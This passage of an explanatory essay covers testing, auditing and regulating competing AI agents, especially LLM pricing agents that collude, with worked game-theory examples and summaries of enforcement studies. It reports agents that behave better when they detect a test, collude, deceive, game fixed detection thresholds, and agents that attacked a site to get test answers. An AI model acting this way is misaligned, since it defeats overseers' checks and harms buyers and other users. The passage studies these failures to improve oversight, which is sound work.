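The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble later use. Three hundred clean runs with one prompt and one rival don't rule out a rate of 1 percent with a different prompt or rival. If the model behaves better when it detects a test, even 30,000 runs could be misleading.

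### Estimating which strategy spreads

Trial runs show how particular agents treat one another. Empirical game analysis uses the results to predict which kind of agent will become more common. Researchers simulate many games between each pair of strategies, put the average payoffs in a table, and calculate which strategy earns more as the mix of agents changes.

In this invented example, each entry is the payoff to the agent named on the left.

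| | Against an honest agent | Against a deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest agent** | 6 | 3 |
| **Deceiver** | 8 | 4 |

Let x be the share of deceivers. If agents meet at random, an honest agent averages 6(1 − x) + 3x = 6 − 3x, and a deceiver averages 8(1 − x) + 4x = 8 − 4x. The deceiver's average is a third higher however common deception becomes.

Suppose that the number of agents of each type grows in proportion to its average payoff, perhaps because companies copy whatever earns most. The ratio of deceivers to honest agents then rises by a third in every round. If deceivers start as 1 percent of agents, they make up about half after 16 rounds and 99 percent after 32. By then, nearly every agent earns about 4, though all would earn 6 if all were honest. A developer who tested a single deceiver among honest agents would see only that it earned 8 instead of 6.

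Den Boer and colleagues did a small analysis of this kind when they compared Q-learning with Exp3 and found a prisoner's dilemma.

The predictions can depend on small differences. Suppose the results of single games have a standard deviation of 4, and researchers simulate 100 games for each entry in the table. The difference between the 4 and the 3 in the last column is then within the margin of error. If the true values were reversed, honest agents would do better whenever more than two-thirds of agents were deceivers, so the two types would coexist and deception wouldn't take over.

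The table also includes only the strategies someone thought of. Suppose a third type of agent checks every claim. It gets 5.5 with an honest agent or another checker, and 4.5 with a deceiver, which gets 2. Checkers would spread among deceivers (4.5 versus 4), honest agents would spread among checkers (6 versus 5.5), and deceivers would spread among honest agents again. The predicted outcome would then be a cycle instead of a permanent takeover by deceivers.

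The number of simulations needed grows quickly as strategies are added. Ten strategies make 55 possible pairs and 715 groups of four, so a market with four sellers would need 71,500 simulations at 100 games per group. Researchers can avoid some of this work by training a new agent to beat the current mix of strategies, adding it to the table, and repeating the process. This also finds strategies that nobody had thought of.

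### Opponents trained to find failures

A trained opponent can find weaknesses that ordinary play misses, as the attacks on KataGo showed. Anthropic already tests its models against attackers that adapt, but these tests measure resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing.

A similar test for competition would reward an opponent whenever the agent under test lied, joined a cartel or sabotaged someone. The opponent wouldn't have to win, so it could learn to make offers or threats that provoke misconduct. This should find rare failures with far fewer runs than random sampling.

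The test needs an automatic way to recognize misconduct. An email that proposes a minimum price is easy to detect. High prices without messages are harder to judge, because the opponent might earn its reward from a market where prices are high for an innocent reason. The test can detect a lie only if it records what the agent knew.

A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but not that it is likely with ordinary rivals. If an attack fails, a different opponent, or the same one with more training, might still find a weakness. Developers also have to repeat the search for weaknesses after each repair, as the experiments in Go showed.

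### Auditing a pricing agent before use

The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law prohibit pricing programs with certain properties, such as punishing rivals for price cuts. Authorities could test a program by feeding it market data and watching which prices it sets. They would not need to prove that firms had agreed on anything, and passing the test could become a condition for selling a program.

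The earlier section on enforcement described two audits. The forced price cut suits testing before release better, when the whole market is simulated anyway, and the regret audit works better once the program is in use.

A certificate would have to specify the test conditions as well as the program. The patient agent in Keppo and colleagues' market would pass a test against the Q-learner that had stopped learning but might fail one against a copy of itself. Its result would also depend on the instructions and market data it received. If its owner changed the instructions or data, or if the program kept learning, the certificate might no longer apply.

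A certifying body could detect some of these behaviors by testing each program against a varied and partly secret set of rivals and repeating the test after every major update. Keeping some rivals secret would make it harder to design a program that behaves well only in the test. But two programs that each pass the test could still learn to collude with each other. Testing every pair on the market would be expensive, and competitors might refuse to hand over their software.

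### Written bans and enforced rules

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with enforced rules in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. The design came from earlier work by Lin and others. Two firms each make two products, and each firm can make one of them at a cost of 40 instead of 50.

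In Lin's version, a product sells for 100 − Q/2 if the firms together make Q units of it. In the one-period Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its cheaper product, it does best to produce 60 units, which sell for 70 each and earn it 1,800. The firms can therefore earn more by dividing the market, and they can do so without communicating.

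Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market under three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, every prompt included a ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a program checked each round for signs of division and penalized firms, first with a warning, then with fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of the round's profit (at least $200), and finally with a temporary suspension. Firms could earn credits that reduced their fines if the market became less concentrated, and they were notified of their status every round.

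The six model configurations were pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including pairs of different models. Each configuration had 15 runs per condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition. The collusion score ranges from 0 to 4 and depends on how much more concentrated and specialized production is than in the Nash equilibrium.

| Condition | Average collusion score | Runs with the highest score |
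|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

Enforced rules lowered the average score in all six configurations. The effect of the written ban varied. The Grok pair's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but the GPT-5 Mini pair's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. In a pricing market, however, Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini responded to instructions to avoid collusion. A written ban may therefore help in some cases, but a regulator couldn't rely on it.

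The fines were large enough to deter collusion if firms were likely enough to receive them. A penalty deters a firm if its size, multiplied by the chance of receiving it, is at least the gain from colluding. With Lin's numbers, a firm gains 356 per round by dividing the market. A 35 percent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, which would deter the firm if the chance of being fined were at least 56 percent. For a 75 percent fine, a 26 percent chance would be enough.

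The rules mostly corrected collusion after it had begun. In 81 of the 90 runs, at least one firm received a warning or penalty, and firms received 427 fines in all. The first warning or penalty took effect around round 5 on average. The notices may also have helped because they specified exactly what firms had to change, which the written ban didn't do. To isolate the effect of the penalties, researchers could send the same notices without penalties.

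### What the collusion score misses

The collusion score measures how firms divide production, not what buyers pay. Lin and others often saw firms make about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. At those outputs, each product would sell for 57.5, below the Nash price, but the market would still get the highest score.

The score can also miss collusion, which is a more worrying mistake. Suppose both firms start from the Nash equilibrium and cut their output of both products by 20 percent. The price rises to 70.7, and each firm earns about 1,586 instead of 1,444. Every market share stays the same, so the collusion score is 0, although buyers pay slightly more than if the firms had divided the market completely.

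The enforcement program had two other alarms, one for sudden joint changes in output and one for firms whose outputs stayed too similar. Firms that cut production gradually and kept their unequal shares might trigger neither. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents could game fixed thresholds.

The agents adapted to the rules only within a run, through their notes and recent history. None had trained against the rules, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement would last. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest training models on the penalties as a next step. This training could teach the models to compete, or to collude in ways the enforcement program doesn't detect. Researchers could check which had happened by looking at the trained models' prices, which the program doesn't use as a signal.

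### Warnings and damages in a pricing market

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) tested three remedies in the pricing market that Fish and colleagues had used for GPT-4. The agents ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 with the same two prompts, one stressing profitability and the other mentioning the benefits of undercutting.

The first remedy was a warning in the prompt that the market was being monitored. The second deducted expected damages from each firm's profit:

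reported profit = profit − φX,

where X is the firm's accumulated overcharge and φ is the probability of detection, which rises with the average market price. The agents weren't told about this formula and saw only the lower profit. The third remedy added a seller that picked its prices at random around 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers.

Garra based the damages on a model that Harrington published in 2005. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price that a cartel eventually charges, because the cartel owes slightly less if it charges slightly less. A fixed fine doesn't change that price, because the fine is the same whatever the cartel charges.

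| Remedy | Average price, profitability prompt | Runs above the Nash price | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 |

The damages brought prices close to the competitive level even though the agents didn't know the rule. By the end, the deduction for agents with the profitability prompt averaged under 5 percent of their profit. The ranking of the remedies is tentative because it rests on one model and only seven runs per condition. Even the result of 0 in 7 is consistent with a true rate of 35 percent.

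The damages rule would be hard to apply in a real market, because the regulator would have to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand. The rule also hasn't been tested on agents that trained against it. Since detection depends on the average price, one seller might overcharge undetected while the other kept the average down. Garra's experiment doesn't show whether agents would learn to do this, or whether it would be profitable.

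### Adding sellers and mixing algorithms

Some of the effect of Garra's third seller was ordinary competition, since having three sellers lowered the competitive price from 1.47 to about 1.38. The two language models charged even less than that, which Garra notes may be more pressure than a regulator would want.

The third seller also couldn't collude, because its prices were random. A real entrant would adapt to the market and might join the collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' market, three patient agents charged 36 percent above the competitive level, which was more than two agents charged. Collusion failed to develop only when there were five sellers. A regulator therefore can't assume that adding one seller will prevent collusion.

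Keppo and colleagues also suggest encouraging firms to use different algorithms and restricting the data they share. They found that prices fell when one agent had less data than the other, so their evidence for restricting data sharing applies to unequal access. A rule that took the same data away from both agents might have a different effect.

Mixing algorithms reduced collusion most when the Q-learner had stopped learning, with the price only 2 percent above the competitive level. When the Q-learner kept learning, the price was 8 percent above that level, compared with 22 percent for two patient language models. Using different language models may not help. A larger and a smaller model colluded almost as well as two equal ones, and in the Cournot market, pairs of models from different companies divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

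### Platform rules that reward price cuts

Online marketplaces decide which sellers shoppers see, so they can reward low prices without knowing the sellers' costs. In *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest studied rules for doing this, using theory and simulated Q-learning sellers.

The simplest rule shows shoppers only the cheapest seller. The demand formula from the earlier pricing experiment shows why this may not be enough. Without the rule, two firms that share the monopoly profit earn 0.338 each per period. A firm that undercuts earns up to 0.412 once, and if its rival then charges the Nash price forever, it earns 0.223 per period afterwards. Collusion can last if the discount factor is at least

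(0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39.

Under the display rule, colluding sellers would both charge 1.80 and split a profit of about 0.552, or 0.276 each. A seller that undercuts by a cent gets nearly the whole 0.552 for one period, but the price war that follows is harsher than it would be without the rule, because it drives profits close to zero. Collusion can therefore last if the discount factor is at least about 0.5. The rule makes collusion harder, but patient sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could still sustain it.

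Johnson and colleagues therefore also studied rules that depend on past behavior. A seller that cuts its price gains an advantage in later periods too, so its rival can't win the customers back just by matching the cut. This raises the reward for undercutting and weakens the threat of punishment. In the simulations, these rules disrupted collusion and lowered prices. They also treat sellers unequally, since a seller may lose its place to a competitor even if both now charge the same price.

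This is better evidence about adaptation than the Cournot market or Garra's experiment provides, because the Q-learners trained under the rules. It may not apply to language models, which Keppo and colleagues say pose different problems for regulators. A language model might read the platform's published rules and plan around them, whereas a Q-learner can respond only to their effect on profit. Platforms that earn commissions on high prices would also need a reason to adopt such rules.

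### The record of past predictions

Several general warnings about groups of agents came true. Anderson points out that Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that such groups might develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single agent has. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* warned that attackers could split a harmful job into harmless-looking parts. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had done this with Claude.

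These successes are weak evidence that anyone can predict a particular failure. The warnings included no dates or probabilities, and Anderson started with the incidents and looked back for warnings that matched, which leaves out warnings that have not come true so far. Most of the incidents also involved agents working together, so they are a poor test of predictions about competing agents.

Specific predictions have a mixed record. The hide-and-seek researchers expected the ramp defense to be the final stage, but the seekers then learned to surf on boxes. Anthropic later concluded that its training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had unintentionally encouraged dishonesty.

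Keppo and colleagues made better predictions when they had a theory to guide them. Their theory implied that differences in patience or access to data would weaken collusion, and in the experiments they did. The theory had no clear implication for models of different sizes, and the researchers were surprised when the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues correctly predicted that a written ban would make little difference on average, but one model's behavior improved and another's got worse.

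Anderson predicts that groups of rogue agents will tend to adopt more ambitious goals than individual agents. The evidence so far is mixed. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face sought each other out after getting stuck, as he would expect, but they kept to the modest goal of getting the answers to their test. He expects the tendency to strengthen as models become more capable, so his prediction will be hard to refute in the near term.

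Developers could make their predictions easier to judge by recording, before each trial, how often they expect each behavior and against which rivals. Suppose a developer predicts that a model will form a cartel in half of its games. If that is right, 20 independent games would produce five or fewer cartels only about 2 percent of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the prediction.
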